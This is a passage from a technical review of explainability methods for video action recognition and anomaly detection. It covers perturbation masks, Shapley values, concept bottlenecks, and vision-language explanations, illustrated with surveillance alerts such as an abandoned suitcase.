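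The replacement can also affect the size of the result. *Accuracy Is Not Evidence* (2026) tests whether models that locate an event in a video depend on seeing that event. Two of the models showed less than half as much dependence when a grey box covered the event as they did with the usual edit, although both still counted as dependent.

An early method for video, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Visually Explaining Video Understanding Networks with Perturbation*, searches for the most useful part of the clip instead of testing segments one by one. It gives every pixel in every frame a mask value between 0, which blurs the pixel, and 1, which keeps it sharp. The search looks for the mask M that gives the highest score while keeping only a set share v of the video:

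maximise Φ(M ⊗ X), with the values of M adding up to v · T · H · W

X is the clip, Φ is the score for the chosen action, and ⊗ is the blurring. T, H and W are the number of frames and their height and width. With v = 0.1, the mask can keep a tenth of the video sharp, spread over space and time in any way. Without a further constraint, the search may select scattered patches that raise the score for no sensible reason. The full method, STEP, therefore adds a penalty that pushes the sharp pixels into compact blobs lasting several frames.

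To test whether STEP finds the right moment, Li and colleagues joined clips of kitchen actions to neighbouring background footage and checked whether the most influential frame fell within the action. Without the penalty, it did so in 34% of clips for one network and 31% for another. With STEP, the figures rose to 47% and 49%, still missing the action in more than half the clips. An older method, designed for the second type of network, reached 57%. These figures measure plausibility, because they count agreement with the segment that people had marked. A faithful explanation would fail this test if the network relied on the background.

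Vasu and colleagues replace STEP's single mask with two. The first shows where the evidence is by keeping some pixels sharp and blurring the rest. The second shows when it occurs by keeping some of the clip's eight frames and replacing each of the others with the nearest kept frame. They worked mostly with classifiers that score the verb and the noun separately, so that the noun's score could guide the first mask and the verb's score could guide the second. In a clip that a classifier labelled "pour water", their method kept two frames, both showing a hand at the tap above a pot. STEP marked regions in nearly every frame of the same clip, including one where the camera had turned away.

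On a large set of kitchen clips, the new method kept 10% of the pixels and about a quarter of the frames, whereas STEP kept 66% of the pixels and could not drop frames. STEP's masks are large partly by design, because it penalises masks that are smaller than a set size as well as those that are larger. The new method's smaller masks did better in deletion tests but worse in insertion tests, which Vasu and colleagues argue favour large masks.

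The method does not fully separate where from when. The noun's score was meant to guide the mask for appearance and the verb's score the mask for movement, but both scores influenced each mask about equally. On Something-Something V2, where the classifier gives one score for the whole action, the selected frames alone preserved its answer in only 13% of clips, so a reviewer who saw only those frames would usually have too little evidence.

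The method can still reveal when a classifier relies on a shortcut. For the verb "wash", it kept an average of 0.8 frames out of eight while the classifier remained about 90% confident. This suggests that the classifier recognises washing, which is a movement, from a still picture, perhaps of a sink. A search takes 11.7 seconds per clip, or about 2 seconds if the computer handles eight clips together. The limit of eight frames is harder to overcome. Eight frames spread over a minute are more than seven seconds apart, so the suitcase's owner could walk out of view between two of them.

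### Evidence that occurs twice

Suppose a model gives a five-segment clip a score of 0.90 (an invented figure) for "person steps over the platform edge". A man does this in segment 2 and again in segment 4.

| Segments removed | Score | Fall from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | – |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.03 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

If the software tests one segment at a time, neither appears to matter much, because each makes up for the loss of the other. A timeline coloured by these results would be almost blank, even though the score collapses when both segments are missing. Testing segments singly therefore misses evidence that occurs twice. Testing every pair would solve the problem here, but not if the man had stepped over the edge three times. It also takes more runs of the model. Five segments make 10 pairs and 32 possible combinations, while 20 segments make 190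 pairs and over a million combinations.

Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing out a total among players, deal with this by averaging a segment's effect over the possible orders of adding the segments. With segments 2 and 4 missing and the other three in place, the score is 0.20. Adding segment 2 first raises the score to 0.87, a gain of 0.67. Adding it after segment 4 raises the score only from 0.88 to 0.90, a gain of 0.02. The average is 0.345. For segment 4, the gains are 0.68 and 0.03, so the average is 0.355. The two values add up to the whole fall of 0.70, and both segments would now stand out on the timeline. To keep the number of units small, *MoCKEFA* (2026) first groups neighbouring frames into shots according to the model's output, then calculates Shapley values for key frames.

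Wijayasingha's method looks for separate sets of frames that are each enough to keep the model's score close to the original. This shows whether two segments with high values were both necessary or either would have been enough, which the values alone don't show. The method removes frames one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal leaves the score highest, and then puts them back in reverse order until the score is within 10% of the original. It sets the restored frames aside and repeats the search on the rest.

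In the example, with whole segments in place of frames, the method first removes segments 1, 3 and 5, assuming they have no influence. It then removes segment 2, which lowers the score from 0.90 to 0.88. Segment 4 is therefore enough on its own, because the score has fallen by only about 2%. The method then sets segment 4 aside and finds that segment 2 is also enough, with a fall of about 3%. When both are removed, the score falls by 78% and the search ends. The reviewer learns that the evidence is in segment 2 or segment 4, and can check each separately. For a real clip of 16 frames, the method needs 135 runs of the model.

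These sets can also help explain mistakes. In one clip, someone pretends to put an object into a backpack and then takes it away, but the network labelled this as stuffing something into something. The frames supporting that label came mainly from the early part of the clip. When Wijayasingha kept only frames chosen to support the correct label, including the one in which the person takes the object back, the correct label's probability rose from 0.09 to 0.91. Even if reviewers don't know the correct label, they have a reason to watch the rest of an action when the marks on a timeline stop halfway through it.

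### Movements as units of explanation

A marked segment tells a reviewer when to look but not which movement counted. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *TraCE*, address this with trajectory concepts, recurring patterns of movement that software finds in training videos. A concept here might be "something moves steadily to the right", whether the thing is a hand, a ball or a suitcase. The method works as follows:

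1. Estimate how far each pixel moves from one frame to the next (its optical flow), and follow it through 16 frames. This gives a path of 15 small steps.
2. Discard paths that start in the background, and keep the 5% of the rest with the most movement.
3. Group similar paths from all the training videos. Each group is one trajectory concept and needs no name. One dataset, in which many actions differ only in direction, yielded 154 of them.
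4. Describe each training video by the share of its paths in each group. If 60 of 200 paths belong to a group, the value for that concept is 0.3.
5. Train a small layer to estimate these values from the output of an existing video network. Similar layers estimate which objects and scenes are present.
6. Train a simple classifier that receives only the concept values and adds them up with a weight for each action.

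A concept's contribution to an action's score is its value times its weight. If "moves right" has a value of 0.5 and a weight of 2 for "push left to right", it adds 1 to that action's score. The display shows the three concepts that contributed most and draws a typical path for each over the video.

The final classifier receives only concept values, so the contributions describe its last step exactly, but they do not show how the network arrives at those values. The explanation also applies only to the new classifier, not to a model that an operator already uses. The new classifier was on average one percentage point less accurate at recognising actions than the ordinary version.

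Lee and colleagues tested whether the concepts affect the classifier's answers in the expected way. On clips where the direction of movement determines the action, accuracy fell from 81% to 57% when they switched off concepts that matched the true direction. Accuracy was 82% when they switched off the same number of concepts for the opposite direction. They could also correct individual errors by switching off a concept. The classifier had labelled a clip of someone pushing an object as "opening bottle", largely because of the object concept "bottle cap", and it gave the right answer without that concept.

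In a user study of TraCE, 50 people recruited online compared pairs of explanations for the same clip and chose the one that better helped them understand the model's prediction. At least 93% of responses favoured TraCE over explanations based on human poses and over those based on verbal descriptions of movement. About 78% favoured it over a method that combined heat maps with concept labels. Participants also rated how well single concepts matched the movement in four clips. TraCE's concepts averaged 4.2 out of 5, against 2.5 for poses and 2.3 for verbal descriptions. The average fell to 2.7 when a random TraCE concept was shown with the same clips, so people were not rating concepts highly just because they were drawn as paths.

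Another 50 people judged explanations of a model's answers to questions about videos. They preferred TraCE to verbal descriptions in 70% of comparisons and to poses in 86%, but every model answer they saw was correct. The results show that people found the explanations clear and helpful. Nobody in either study had to accept or reject a prediction, so the results don't show whether the explanations would help a reviewer catch more false alerts.

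TraCE is also a poor fit for the abandoned suitcase. A suitcase that stands still leaves no path after step 2, and 16 frames at 25 frames per second last about two-thirds of a second, far short of the 60 seconds in the alert rule. TraCE would be better suited to showing that someone pushed the suitcase over. A moving camera also causes problems because it shifts every pixel at once, and optical flow can mix that shift with the movement of people and objects.

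### Timelines, thumbnails and track graphs

The simplest way to show influential moments is to colour them on the timeline that reviewers already use to move through the video. Segments that are each enough on their own for the detection could share a colour, so that the reviewer knows that checking one does not check the others. An alert can also include the most influential frame as a thumbnail, which suits a list of 109 alerts. But a single frame cannot show change. In one of Wijayasingha's examples, the network needed two frames to recognise a camera approaching an object, one with the object far away and one with it close up. Either frame alone would look like an ordinary picture of the object, so the alert would need both thumbnails to show the approach.

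The moments annotators need to check are often those where the tracking has gone wrong. *Rapid Object Annotation* (Denil, 2024) describes a tool in which a person clicks on an object in a few frames and the software fills in its position and box in the others. Two small graphs beneath the timeline show how far the object's position shifts from each frame to the next (in blue) and how much the area of its box changes (in red). If the track of a suitcase with a box of 2,400 pixels slips onto a bench with a box of 6,000, both lines spike at that frame. A button takes the annotator to the largest shift in position.

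Labelling six 30-second videos took 37 minutes without the graphs, 34.5 minutes with them and 32.5 minutes with the button as well. The videos were the same each time, so practice may account for some of this modest gain. The software also needed up to a second to recalculate a track, which made the graphs less useful.

A sudden change in the graphs can come from a jolt to a handheld camera, which shifts the object's position, rather than from an error. An error can also produce little change. If a track passes from one suitcase to an identical one beside it, the area hardly changes and the position moves by only the width of a suitcase, so the annotator has to notice the swap in the video itself.

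### When a track joins two different objects

When an unfilmed corridor separates two cameras, a tracker can predict an object's path from its motion much less reliably than within one camera's view, so it has to rely more on appearance and timing. Appearance can be hard to match because angle and lighting change from camera to camera, and people in uniform look alike.

Eurasia Review's 2026 commentary *When AI Cameras Invent A Journey Nobody Took* uses a hypothetical hospital case to show how joining clips can mislead a reviewer. At 8:14 one camera records someone entering the pharmacy, and at 8:20 another records a nurse crossing the lobby. The software labels both as the same person and joins the clips. Both clips are genuine, but the security officer who watches them concludes that the nurse came from the pharmacy, a journey no camera recorded.

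Heat maps would not help the officer, because both detections are correct and the error is in the link between them. High scores on standard tests are little reassurance either. MOTChallenge, a widely used set of tracking tests, covers single cameras and treats a person who leaves the view and comes back as someone new, so it does not measure how often software mistakes two people on different cameras for the same person.

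A broken track, the opposite of a false join, gives one person two identities and can hide a real intrusion. Setting the software to join sightings more readily tends to reduce broken tracks but increase false joins, so Eurasia Review recommends counting the two errors separately. It also recommends that the software be able to leave an uncertain link open.

The timeline should therefore show any gap in the record. If it draws one unbroken line from 8:14 to 8:20, the officer has no reason to question it. It should instead break the line and show the length of the gap, the last frame before it and the first frame after it, so that it is clear someone has to decide whether both frames show the same person. Denil's tool does something similar for short stretches of video. It marks the frames that a person annotated and draws the software's estimates in a different colour.

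The same care applies to any report the software writes. "A nurse appears in the lobby" describes a recording, but "the nurse left the pharmacy" describes something no camera recorded. If the officer rejects the link, the correction has to reach every alert, report and searchable record that repeated it. Otherwise the false journey stays on file even after it is removed from the screen.

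## Explanations built from named objects, actions and relations

A heat map can show an operator that the detector responded to the side of a bench, but she has to guess what it recognised there. Some systems first recognise things people have names for, such as "person", "suitcase" and "put down", and then derive or justify their answer from those names. If an alert lists "suitcase, 0.9" and "person nearby, 0.1", she can check each item against the video, and may find that the suitcase is real but the software missed its owner.

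### Answering questions about kitchen videos

*Explainable Activity Recognition in Videos* (Roy, Nourani and colleagues) describes a system that answers yes-or-no questions about cooking videos, such as "Did the person cut a carrot?" It represents an activity as an action, an object and a location, for example (cut, carrot, cutting board). It uses 28 labels: 12 actions, 7 objects, 8 locations and one label for "nothing".

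The first layer is GoogLeNet, an image classifier that the team retrained to give a separate yes or no for each of the 28 labels. It processes one frame at a time and draws no boxes. The second layer treats GoogLeNet's labels as readings from an unreliable sensor and estimates the true ones. The team call this layer a dynamic cutset network. It combines three ideas:

1. A cutset network is a tree whose forks each concern one label, with a probability on every branch. At the end of each path, a small model covers the remaining labels and lets each depend directly on at most one other.
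2. In a conditional cutset network, the probabilities on the branches vary from frame to frame. Small classifiers compute them from GoogLeNet's labels.
3. The dynamic version also takes in the labels of the previous frame, because activities rarely change from one frame to the next.

For a video of n frames, the model is

P(y₁, …, yₙ | x₁, …, xₙ) = P(y₁ | x₁) × ∏ᵢ₌₂ⁿ P(yᵢ | xᵢ, yᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ stands for GoogLeNet's labels for frame i, and yᵢ stands for the true labels. As an example with invented numbers, suppose GoogLeNet labels one frame "cut" and "orange" in the middle of a long run of frames labeled "cut" and "carrot". At the first fork, the probability that the action is "cut" is 0.9. At the next fork, the probability that the object is a carrot is 0.8 despite the label "orange", because the previous frame had a carrot. The probability of cutting a carrot is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72,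 and the second layer changes "orange" to "carrot".

The tree makes such calculations fast and exact for a single frame, but not for a whole video, as Roy, Nourani and colleagues acknowledge in *Explainable Activity Recognition in Videos using Deep Learning and Tractable Probabilistic Models*. For a whole video, the software draws 100 random sequences of labels, frame by frame, and estimates the probabilities from them. Both the answer and the explanation come from this sample.

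When a new video arrives, the software groups consecutive frames with the same most likely activity into segments and stores them with their probabilities. It answers "yes" if a segment matches every part of the question. Otherwise it answers "no" and shows near misses, which are segments that match two parts or, if there are none, one part. If the question is whether the person took a knife out of the drawer, a near miss might show someone taking a peeler out of it. Near misses give the reviewer something to check. For example, an analyst looking for an abandoned suitcase might discover that the software found the right event but labelled the suitcase a backpack.

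The display has three parts. Marks under the video's progress bar show the relevant segments, and clicking one jumps to it. A table beside the video lists the three most likely combinations, such as (cut, carrot, cutting board), (cut, carrot, plate) and (cut, orange, plate). Below the table, a bar shows each component's score. A score of 100% for "cut" and 60% for "carrot" means the action is almost certain but the object could be something else, perhaps an orange.

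| Test | GoogLeNet alone | With the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking: action, object and location all correct | 79.2% | 81.7% |
| Cooking: Jaccard index | 0.861 | 0.867 |
| Laboratory: Jaccard index | 0.630 | 0.831 |

The Jaccard index is IoU for sets of labels. It is the number of labels that the prediction and the truth share, divided by the number that appear in either. The second layer helped only slightly on the cooking videos but a lot on the laboratory video, where bottles and test tubes look alike and GoogLeNet alone did much worse. But the team tested on only three cooking videos and one laboratory video, so the large gain could be specific to that one video. Their experiments with users, which had mixed results, all used cooking videos.

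### Naming what is unusual

An operator often needs a reason for an alert about something nobody thought to ask about. Szymanowicz, Cipolla and Charles (2021), in *X-MAN*, built a system that learns what is normal in a scene and names the feature that makes an event unusual. It works as follows:

1. An object detector finds people and objects, and a second network estimates what each person is doing with each object.
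2. The software describes every person–object pair with 112 numbers: 29 for interactions such as holding or riding, 81 for classes of object, and 2 for the width and height of the person's box, which give a rough idea of the person's distance from the camera.
3. It compresses these to about 20 numbers and fits a Gaussian mixture model, which represents normal footage as a few clusters, each with a centre and a spread.
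4. It flags a frame if any pair in it is too improbable under this model.

To explain an alert, the software finds the nearest normal cluster and breaks down the distance to its centre by named feature:

d² = Σᵢ Σⱼ (vᵢ − yᵢ) · Aᵢⱼ · (vⱼ − yⱼ)

The vector v contains the 112 numbers for the pair, and y contains those for the centre of the cluster. The weights A are larger for features that vary little in normal footage. Each term with i = j involves a single feature, and the largest of these terms indicates the cause. In this invented example, a man holds a bicycle on a path where people usually carry bags.

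| Feature | Normal | Observed | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hold" | 0.7 | 0.8 | 5 | 0.05 |
| "Bag" | 0.8 | 0 | 4 | 2.56 |
| "Bicycle" | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 8.10 |
| Height of the person's box | 120 pixels | 130 pixels | 0.005 | 0.50 |

The operator learns that the event is "holding a bicycle", that the closest normal event is "holding a bag" and that the bicycle distinguishes the two. *X-MAN* also shows the terms for pairs of features in a grid, but leaves them out of the scores used to identify a cause. If someone rides a dog where riding and dogs are each common but nobody normally rides a dog, much of what is unusual may lie in the omitted terms. *Leveraging Multimodal LLM Descriptions of Activity for Explainable Semi-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2025) makes the same comparison with the closest normal event, but in sentences.

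Using named features reduces accuracy somewhat. On the UCSD Ped2 dataset, *X-MAN* had an AUC (the chance that a random unusual frame scores higher than a random normal one) of 84.4%, compared with 97.0% for the best method in its comparison. On the harder ShanghaiTech dataset, the figures were 70.4% and 72.8%. The team also measured how well the system named the causes that people had marked, using mean average precision, which is 100% if the right causes always rank first. The system scored 42.1% on Ped2 and 11.7% on ShanghaiTech. Removing the interactions lowered these scores to 21.2% and 7.6%. Even with the interactions, an operator would still need to check the video before relying on the named cause.

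*X-MAN* is also badly suited to the abandoned suitcase because it describes only pairs that include a person. A suitcase alone on an empty platform produces no numbers and no alert. A scene graph would be more flexible because it represents any objects as points and the relations between them as lines, so it can include "suitcase next to bench". *VADER* (2025) uses such relations to detect anomalies that appearance alone does not reveal, such as a person running against a crowd.

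### Checking for physical contact

Pérez, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CReLeRI*, start from written descriptions and then look for the things they mention. Their system has no fixed list of actions. It processes a video in these steps:

1. Cut the video wherever the camera shot or the action changes.
2. Detect and track the objects, and make a copy of the clip for each one with a box around it.
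3. Have a vision-language model, which takes video and produces text, describe what each tracked actor does.
4. Have a language model extract the action and its arguments, meaning the people and things involved. "A man puts a suitcase on a bench" would give "put" with the arguments man, suitcase and bench. The software then groups similar results and picks the likeliest.
5. Locate these arguments in the picture with two further models, and follow their outlines through the clip.
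6. Estimate each argument's distance from the camera in a sample of frames, and keep only those in physical contact in three dimensions.

The last step uses estimated depth to separate objects that overlap on the screen but are far apart in the scene. If a man walks past five metres in front of a suitcase, the software can drop the claim that he is holding it. The reviewer sees a timeline with a colour for each action. Clicking on a segment plays it with the objects outlined and named and the points of contact marked in yellow.

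But many relations involve no contact, such as looking at an object, pointing at it or walking away from it. The suitcase alert depends on a lack of contact, so a filter that keeps only touching objects could remove the suitcase as soon as its owner lets go.

The processing is far too slow for live alerts. On ten Nvidia A100 graphics processors, a 15-second video takes 10 minutes and a one-minute video takes 30 minutes. If each of the 109 alerts in the earlier example came with a 15-second clip, processing the clips one after another would take about 18 hours. Pérez and colleagues report no accuracy figures or user tests, so it is unclear how many false descriptions the contact check catches or how many true ones it discards.

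### When the answer has to pass through the list

The cooking system and *X-MAN* compute their answers from the named parts, so changing a label from "orange" to "carrot" can change the answer to a question about carrots. In CReLeRI, the vision-language model describes the action directly from the video, and the software looks for the objects afterwards. The outlines help a reviewer check the description, but they don't show what led the model to produce it.

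A concept bottleneck is a model that can reach its answer only through a list of scores for concepts, which are properties with human names. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) sets out the idea, which has two parts:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first part, g, turns the image or clip x into concept scores ĉ. The second, f, computes the answer ŷ from those scores alone. When f is a weighted sum, as in TraCE, each concept contributes its score times its weight. *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (Stropeni, Zaccaria and colleagues, 2025) ranks concepts by this contribution to explain defects in photographs of products.

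Suppose a bottleneck for the platform raises an alert when the total is above zero. The numbers are again invented.

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution | Contribution after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitcase standing still | 0.9 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Person within three metres | 0.2 | −3 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| Constant | – | – | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Total | – | – | 0.7 | −1.7 |

The operator sees the owner standing beside the suitcase and changes the second score from 0.2 to 1. The total falls to −1.7 and the alert disappears. Her change corrects both the alert and the reason for it without retraining the model.

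*Concepts in Motion* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to video. Its model, MoTIF, divides a clip into short windows and scores every concept in each window. It follows each concept through time separately, so a display can show which concept mattered and when. On UCF101, a collection of clips of 101 human actions, MoTIF was 98.0% accurate, close to the 99.6% of the best conventional model in the comparison. On Something-Something V2, it was only 40.4% accurate, against 76.8% for the best conventional model. That dataset's labels, such as "putting something onto something", depend on relations and movement, which a list of visible things captures poorly. Letting the concepts influence one another can raise accuracy, but makes it harder to tell what each concept contributed. *Drop the Details, Get the Gist* (2026) describes concept-based video recognition as still at an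 early stage.

Software can also add a list or caption to a finished detector, which preserves the detector's accuracy, but the added text may have nothing to do with its score. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026) report in *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* that systems that both score and describe anomalies usually do so in separate branches, and the score does not depend on the description. They told one such system, Holmes-VAU, to ignore one of the people in a clip of a robbery. The explanation changed but the score stayed nearly the same, so correcting such an explanation would not change the alert.

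Named parts can still help test a finished detector. D'Amicantonio and Bondarev represent a clip as a graph of agents, their actions and the outcomes. They hide part of the graph, regenerate the detector's input from the rest and measure how much the score changes. In all six detectors they tested, hiding the chains that led to outcomes changed the score far more than hiding the same number of random items. Those chains include ordinary events as well as the crime, so the result doesn't show that a detector responded to the crime itself.

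### The parts are still opaque

All these systems use neural networks to recognise the parts, and the list of parts does not explain how the networks do so. Roy and colleagues say they do not try to explain how GoogLeNet uses pixels. A score of 60% for "carrot" could come from the colour, the shape or the chopping board underneath. They reply that users can learn how the whole system behaves, for example that it recognises an orange only when a knife and a cutting board are also in view. Heat maps rarely reveal such patterns, but users need to see many videos to notice one, and an operator may have only a single alert.

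A simpler check is for the reviewer to look at the footage herself. If the object is plainly a carrot, it hardly matters how the network recognised it. This works less well when the footage is dark or the object is far away, because the label "suitcase" on a blurred shape is as hard to verify as the alert itself. A heat map for that one label could help.

*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that a concept score can also contain information that its name does not suggest, which researchers call leakage. Suppose the score for "suitcase" tends to be 0.91 at night and 0.89 by day. The final layer could use this small difference to raise more alerts at night, although the list has no concept for the time of day. The operator would see "suitcase, 0.9" in both cases. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a model's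 accuracy exceeds the highest accuracy possible from the true concepts. If the true concepts allow at most 80% accuracy and the model reaches 90%, the extra ten points must have come from something the list doesn't name.

The risk depends partly on training. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes leakage when the final part learns from the first part's graded scores, whether developers train the two parts together or one after the other. They can instead train the final part on true yes-or-no labels. *Concept Bottleneck Models* found that corrections could also fail when joint training had put too much emphasis on the final answer.

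*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses another remedy, rounding every score to yes or no before computing the answer. This removes the difference between 0.91 and 0.89, but also the difference between a clear suitcase and a doubtful one. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) keeps graded scores and penalises surplus information during training. In its tests on still images, accuracy rose steadily as the testers corrected more concepts. Models with yes-or-no concepts started with far lower accuracy and gained little from the first few corrections, which are the only ones a busy operator is likely to make.

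Accurate corrections can still make detection worse. When Stropeni and colleagues replaced wrong concept scores with the true ones, defect detection improved for most products but got worse for transistors and toothbrushes. They attribute the decline to the short concept lists for those two products, which gave each correction too much influence.

### What the vocabulary leaves out

A system with 28 labels can describe events only with those labels. If someone drops a phone into the sink, the cooking system has to describe the event with one of its seven objects or with none. This matters most for security, because rare events are the most likely to be missing from a standard vocabulary. Szymanowicz and colleagues' networks had not learned categories for all the unusual events in their dataset, so the researchers scored explanations only on the categories that overlapped. *X-MAN* may still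 flag an event it has no label for, if the event looks like an odd mixture of known features, but the explanation will then name the wrong thing.

Knab and colleagues have a vision-language model write the list by suggesting objects and actions from training videos, so nobody has to think of them all. The list is longer, but still limited to what those videos contain. CReLeRI allows any words a vision-language model produces, but the model may describe things that are not in the video.

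Stropeni and colleagues add a second branch that detects visual departures from normal products without using concepts. Either branch can flag an image. The concept branch determined the result in 88% to 91% of cases, so in about one case in ten the listed concepts were not the reason for the result, and a display should mark those cases. When the only defects available for training were artificial, the visual branch alone had an AUC of 0.90, against 0.77 for the concept branch and 0.81 for the two together. Using concepts may therefore reduce accuracy most where real examples are scarce, as they are for most security incidents.

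### Errors passed from stage to stage

Each stage works with the previous stage's output. In two of the three false alerts that Szymanowicz and colleagues show from *X-MAN*, the anomaly model worked properly, but the object detector had reported an object that wasn't there. They argue that the explanation makes such errors easy to spot. This is convincing for false alerts, because an operator can dismiss an alert that names a bicycle when the video shows none. When the detector misses an object, however, the list has no entry to check. Roy and colleagues found that their display drew more attention to false detections than to misses. They later built an overview for developers that shows the score of every label throughout a video.

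Longer chains of processing stages are more likely to produce an error. CReLeRI has about nine stages, from cutting the video to estimating depth. If each stage were right 95% of the time and errors were independent, all nine would be right for about 63% of clips.

A later stage can also repair earlier mistakes, as the second layer of the cooking system does, but this depends on activities lasting more than a moment. If someone slips a wallet out of a bag in a few frames, the correct labels for those frames may look like sensor noise, and the second layer may replace them with the preceding labels. A reviewer could catch this if the display showed the original labels next to their replacements.

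## Written explanations from vision-language models

A vision-language model can describe an alert in a sentence such as "a man puts down a suitcase and walks away". An operator can read the sentence in a few seconds, and it can cover several people, their actions and the order of events without being limited to a list of 28 labels. But the model can describe something that never happened just as fluently, and even a correct description may be unrelated to the reason for the alert.

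### Where the text comes from

In some systems, one model both flags an event and writes the reason. In others, a detector raises the alert and a separate model then describes the footage.

Separating detection from explanation saves computing time. *Guided Zero-Shot Anomaly Explanation for Anonymized Crowd Video Monitoring* (Asres, Jiao and Omlin, 2026) presents XAVAD, a system in which a small detector watches the video continuously and a slower vision-language model runs only after an alert. But the model that writes the text has no information about what raised the detector's score. Suppose a shadow on the platform sets off the detector just as a man runs for his train. The text might read "a man runs along the platform". This is true, but the operator will probably assume the running man caused the alert. She can use the text to help decide whether anyone is in danger, but not to find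 out what the detector got wrong.

When one model both flags an object and explains the flag, the text and the flag come from the same network and the same frames, but the text can still be unfaithful. The model generates the text a word or part of a word at a time, based on the images, its instructions and the text so far. Nothing in this process requires the words to match the calculations behind the flag. If the flag comes first, the text can be a justification made up afterwards. If the text comes first, the flag may depend on it, but the model might have given the same flag after quite different text.

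A single product can also keep the two jobs apart internally, as Holmes-VAU does with its separate branches.

### One account of a whole event

A long video contains more images than a vision-language model can take in at once, so many systems cut it into short segments and ask about each one separately. With segments of 16 frames at 25 frames per second, a one-minute fight gets more than 90 descriptions, which may contradict one another. Piehl and Ye (2026), in *LATERN*, give the model some memory of earlier footage and combine its answers into one account per event. They use an existing model, InternVL2-8B, without retraining it:

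1. The software stores one picture from each recent segment and picks up to four that differ most from one another.
2. After every five segments, the model summarises these pictures in a few bullet points. Its instructions forbid it to guess at intentions or call anything normal or abnormal.
3. CLIP, a network that measures how well a text fits an image, compares the summary with the current frames. The software ignores the summary if the match is weak or spread too evenly over the frames.
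4. The model receives eight frames from the current segment, plus the summary if it passed, and returns a yes or no with an explanation.
5. The software converts each answer into an evidence score. It then halves the video repeatedly to find stretches with high scores, and keeps at most six.
6. For each stretch, the model receives sample frames and up to ten of the earlier explanations, and writes an account of no more than four sentences.

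The check in step 3 was necessary. On UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance videos of crimes and accidents, the model alone had an AUC of 86.4%. Adding unchecked summaries lowered this to 84.7%, while checked summaries raised it slightly, to 86.7%. A wrong description can therefore make detection worse before any reviewer reads it, because the model uses it to interpret what comes next.

The evidence score in step 5 is unusual because it depends partly on the words of the explanation:

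score = 0.90 × flag + 0.05 × alarming words − 0.25 × denials

The flag is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The alarming words come from a fixed list that includes "gun", "knife", "steal" and "running", and the denials are phrases such as "no anomaly". The software limits the result to between 0 and 1. If the model flags a segment and describes a man running with a knife, the score is 0.90 + 0.10 = 1.00. A single denial in the explanation of a flagged segment would reduce the score to 0.65. If the model describes a man running for his train and doesn't flag the segment, the word "running" still adds 0.05.

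The explanation therefore affects the result only slightly. Removing the two word counts lowered the full system's AUC from 87.6% to 87.4%, while removing the yes-or-no flag lowered it to 67.0%. The word counts also don't show how the model arrived at its yes or no. The reviewer reads a separate account, which the model writes after the software has chosen the stretch of video, so that account cannot have caused the alert. Piehl and Ye argue that the account is tied to the evidence that triggered the selection, because the model writes it from the explanations of high-scoring segments. That shows where the account's material came from, but not whether those explanations were faithful.

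LATERN was only slightly more accurate than VERA, an earlier system that judges segments separately and had an AUC of 86.6% on UCF-Crime. Merging segments makes more difference to a reviewer, since it reduced the average number of flagged stretches per video from 14.9 to 2.5.

### Notes on each object

In a factory, the fault may be a small change in one object, such as a leak from a tube, and a description of the whole scene can easily leave it out. Yuan, Long and colleagues (2026), in *O-VAD*, have the model take notes on each object before it decides whether anything is wrong:

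1. GPT-5 lists the objects in the scene, and SAM 3 outlines them.
2. Other models follow the outlines through the video, including pieces that break off and liquid that escapes.
3. A vision-language model compares earlier and later frames with the same object outlined, and notes any change, its severity and a possible cause.
4. From these notes and some sample frames, the model infers the purpose of the process, what should have happened and what went wrong. It lists possible faults with a confidence for each.
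5. The model compares the doubtful faults with the video again.

The final report names the type of fault, the object, the frames, the severity and a likely cause. In one test, a clamped plastic bottle leaked between frames 60 and 80. GPT-5, given the same reasoning instructions as O-VAD but no notes on the objects, reported no leakage. O-VAD recorded the bottle gradually losing its shape and then releasing liquid at frame 60.

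Step 5 keeps any fault with a confidence above 0.8 and drops any below 0.2, in both cases without a second look. Between these limits, the software multiplies the original confidence by the result of the second look and keeps the fault if the product is at least 0.3. For example, if the original confidence is 0.6 and the second look confirms the fault with a confidence of 0.7, the product is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 and the fault stays in the report. If the second look rejects the fault with the same confidence, the product is 0.6 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.18 and the fault is dropped. Yuan and colleagues exempt faults above 0.8 because they consider the evidence for them overwhelming, but an invented fault also enters the report without a second look if the model's confidence in it is above 0.8.

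The notes clearly affect the verdict. When the team removed them, the system found no faults in three of the four categories tested. This is better evidence of a link between explanation and output than LATERN's word counts, but it applies to the notes as a whole, not to any one sentence in the report.

O-VAD is still a weak detector. On Phys-AD, a set of videos of machines handling 22 kinds of object, its average AUC for whole videos was 0.58, where guessing would give 0.50. GPT-5 alone scored 0.50. S3R, a conventional detector that needs training, scored 0.56 in Yuan and colleagues' main results but 0.61 in their supplement, which would put it ahead of O-VAD. The frame numbers in the reports also look more precise than they are. When O-VAD was tested on picking out the faulty frames, its AUC was 0.51 on one dataset and 0.52 on another.

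### Explaining alerts in anonymised footage

XAVAD is designed for crowds, and it covers every person with a solid colour to protect their privacy. The detector and the explanation software both receive the masked footage. After an alert, the operator gets three things:

- **A category.** CLIP compares each frame with written descriptions of events such as fighting, and the software picks the category with the best match in any frame.
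- **A heat map.** This shows which part of the best-matching frame fits the category.
- **A description.** A small vision-language model, usually from the InternVL family, writes a short account of the event.

None of the three comes from inside the detector. The heat map is especially easy to misread because it looks like the maps that methods such as D-RISE produce for a detection, but it shows why CLIP matched the picture with words such as "person holding a gun". If the detector reacted to something else, the map won't show it.

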